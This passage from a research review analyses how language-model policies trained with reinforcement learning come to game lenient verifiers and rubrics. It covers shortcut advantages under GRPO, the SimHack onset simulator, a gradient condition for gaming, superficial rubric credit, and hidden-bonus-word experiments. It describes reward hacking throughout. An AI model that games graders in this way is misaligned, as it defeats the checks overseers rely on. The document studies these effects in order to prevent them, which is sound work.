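The factor of 7/8 appears because this version of GRPO divides by the sample standard deviation. An accepted shortcut has an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one of the eight answers rewarded, and 0.35 if seven are. During the first ten steps, the easily fooled judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones. The advantage of an accepted shortcut was therefore about 2.6 times as large on the hard problems.

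The judge doesn't accept every shortcut, and the rejected ones have a negative advantage. If the judge accepts a shortcut with probability $f$, its average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{f-q}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}}$$

A shortcut that works half the time has an average advantage of +0.75 when the judge accepts 20% of all answers, but −0.29 when it accepts 64%, so training on easy problems would discourage it. The product of this average and propensity separates exploited from unexploited patterns even better than exposure does, mostly because it accounts for high-exposure patterns that stayed rare on easy problems.

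The two sets drew on different mixes of problem collections, so difficulty may not be the only cause. But it is the most likely one, because Wong and colleagues also saw less gaming on easier coding problems.

### The same flaw under different recipes

Deng and colleagues recorded 325 coding runs with 33 training recipes, which took about 9,000 A100 GPU-hours. They found that a policy that games more often before training doesn't always reach the onset of gaming sooner. The number of rollouts, the learning rate and the order of the prompts also changed the timing. Starting with easy prompts, a common choice, led to earlier gaming than many other orders did. They suggest this is because the hard prompts are left until later, when few correct answers compete with the shortcut.

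Their simulator, SimHack, treats the onset as a distribution. It describes each prompt by the probabilities that the policy answers correctly, games the tests or does something else. At each simulated step, it draws a batch of outcomes and then adjusts the probabilities, including those of other prompts, by amounts learned from real runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives 100 possible onsets for a recipe.

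Deng and colleagues fitted the SimHack simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict the onset for eight recipes with a 4-billion-parameter model. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% when predicting from five real runs. One recipe has zero error under both methods, probably because its runs never reached the threshold and so were all assigned the last step as their onset. Without that recipe, the average errors are 12.9% and 26.9%.

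The predictions were good enough to help delay gaming. When the team used SimHack to choose four prompt orders, gaming in real training began 96.6% later on average than with four ordinary orders. The ten reference runs took about 133 GPU-hours, less than three runs of the larger model take.

These results are compatible with Lyu and colleagues', who use exposure to rank flaws within one run, where the learning rate, prompts and competition from honest answers are the same for every flaw. Deng and colleagues compare runs in which these things differ. In Lyu and colleagues' own data, exposure also predicted exploitation less well across a wider range of runs. Among hard-problem runs, a run's highest exposure predicted whether any exploitation would occur with an AUROC (the chance of ranking a run with exploitation above one without) of 0.98. With the easy-problem runs included, this fell to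 0.87.

Chance also affects what happens after the onset. Two of Lyu and colleagues' runs used the same judge and the same two patterns at the same doses. "{" took over at step 40 in both, but "Thought process:" then took over at step 50 in one run and step 170 in the other. Small differences in onset between CHERRL's single runs could also be due to chance, but the gap of almost 400 steps between tone and self-praise probably isn't.

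### A condition that combines the accounts

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive a condition that contains both CHERRL's idea and a form of exposure. They divide answers into correct ones ($G$), gamed ones that the judge accepts ($H$) and rejected ones ($N$). For each group, $s$ is the direction in which the policy's weights would have to move to make that group more likely. If $h$ is the share of accepted answers that are gamed, this share grows whenever

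$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + h\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive if learning to give correct answers instead of rejected ones also makes gamed answers more likely relative to correct ones. This is close to Wang and colleagues' idea that training on good answers can spread a shortcut, though their odds ratio measures it only indirectly.

The second term grows with $h$, which is exposure divided by the total number of accepted answers. With an exposure of 2 and 256 answers per step, $h$ is 4% if the judge accepts a fifth of all answers, but only 1.2% if it accepts 64%. The condition therefore also helps explain why the same exposure is less dangerous on easy problems, where the judge accepts more answers.

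In Moya and colleagues' simulations of a simple policy, correctness rose throughout when gamed answers made up 10% of accepted answers at the start. At 30%, it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The derivation assumes a yes-or-no reward, infinitely small updates and a judge that never rejects a correct answer. Its directions are also hard to measure in a large model, so it is more useful for understanding the other results than for predicting a particular run.

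### Should exposure hold for rubrics?

Lyu and colleagues tested one small policy on maths answers that the judge either accepted or rejected. Their shortcuts replace the whole answer, while an answer that games a rubric usually contains real content as well. But their average-advantage formula has a natural equivalent for scores between 0 and 1. If a share $p$ of answers uses a habit, those answers score $\Delta$ more than the rest on average, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's scores, then the push towards the habit is

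$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

Suppose a rubric has 30 equal criteria, and 30% of answers mention a required topic without explaining it, which earns about 0.033 for a criterion the answer doesn't meet. Another trick makes the judge much more lenient and adds 0.4 to the score, but appears in only one answer in a thousand. Training would push the policy towards the common habit about 17 times as strongly as towards the rare trick, so the policy would probably learn to make superficial mentions long before it learned the trick.

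This fits the runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, where undeserved credit went mostly to near misses, such as half-met requirements. Ordinary answers already contain many near misses, so a policy doesn't need to discover them.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested a graded reward more directly. Its policy explains access-control decisions by naming which of ten features mattered, and a program computes the right answer exactly. In one pair of runs, the training reward checked whether the named features were enough to determine the decision but did not penalize superfluous ones. The average number of features named rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in one run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, although often only about three mattered. The true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and 0.64 in the two runs. The policy already named too many features at the start, so it could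 exploit the flaw simply by naming more.

Auditing the reward before training can reveal this kind of flaw, but not how much harm it will do. Arunkumar and colleagues found that the same flaw lowered the score by 0.22 points compared with training on the exact reward in their first implementation, but by only 0.02 to 0.10 points in ten runs of a second implementation. Exposure may have the same limit, since it also describes the start of a run.

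A habit must also transfer between prompts to spread. In one of Deng and colleagues' coding environments, a program could earn full reward by passing only the examples shown in the prompt. Honest but wrong attempts did this more often than programs with hard-coded answers, but hard-coding eventually dominated. Hard-coding works on many problems, whereas a particular wrong algorithm helps with one. An experimenter who estimates $p$ for a rubric should therefore count general habits, such as naming every possible diagnosis, rather than individual grading errors.

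The finding that easy prompts are safe is the least likely to generalize. In Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter Llama model earned a hidden bonus for using the word "silver" while following visible writing rules. The table shows how soon the word appeared in half of its answers.

| How the visible rules were scored | Steps until half the answers gamed |
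| --- | --- |
| All rules must hold (almost never achieved) | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule (always achieved) | 47 |
| Any one rule (always achieved) | 51 |
| Average over all nine rules | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | 77 |

Gaming came sooner when the task was too easy or too hard. In both cases, honest answers all score the same, so only the bonus separates them. In Lyu and colleagues' maths runs, a correct answer already earns full reward, so a shortcut can't add to it. A real rubric falls between these two setups, because a shortcut can add credit to a good answer, but only for criteria that the answer doesn't already meet. Each row seems to be a single run, so the order of neighbouring rows may be due to chance.

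Prime Intellect also tested different bonus words in stories about a forest. "Midnight", which appeared in 1.6% of stories before training, took 18 steps to appear in half of them, and "copper", at 0.3%, took 45. "Tuesday", at 0.16%, had reached 48% by step 100. Rare shortcuts therefore spread more slowly, but a policy can still learn them. Lyu and colleagues' timing curve would put the onset for "copper" after step 700, so its constants don't apply to this different training recipe.

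Rare exploits are also the hardest to measure. If an exploit is missing from 4,000 sampled answers, its true frequency could still be 0.075%. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes a way to sample rare exploits deliberately and correct for the oversampling, but its early estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude.

CHERRL could test the rubric version of exposure by offering two bonuses at once. Suppose one shortcut appears in 10% of the untrained policy's answers and earns 0.1, while another appears in 0.5% and earns 0.5. If the answers are otherwise equally good, the formula predicts nearly four times as much push toward the common shortcut, although its bonus is a fifth as large. An experimenter could record that prediction, then train three seeds for about 430 H100-hours.
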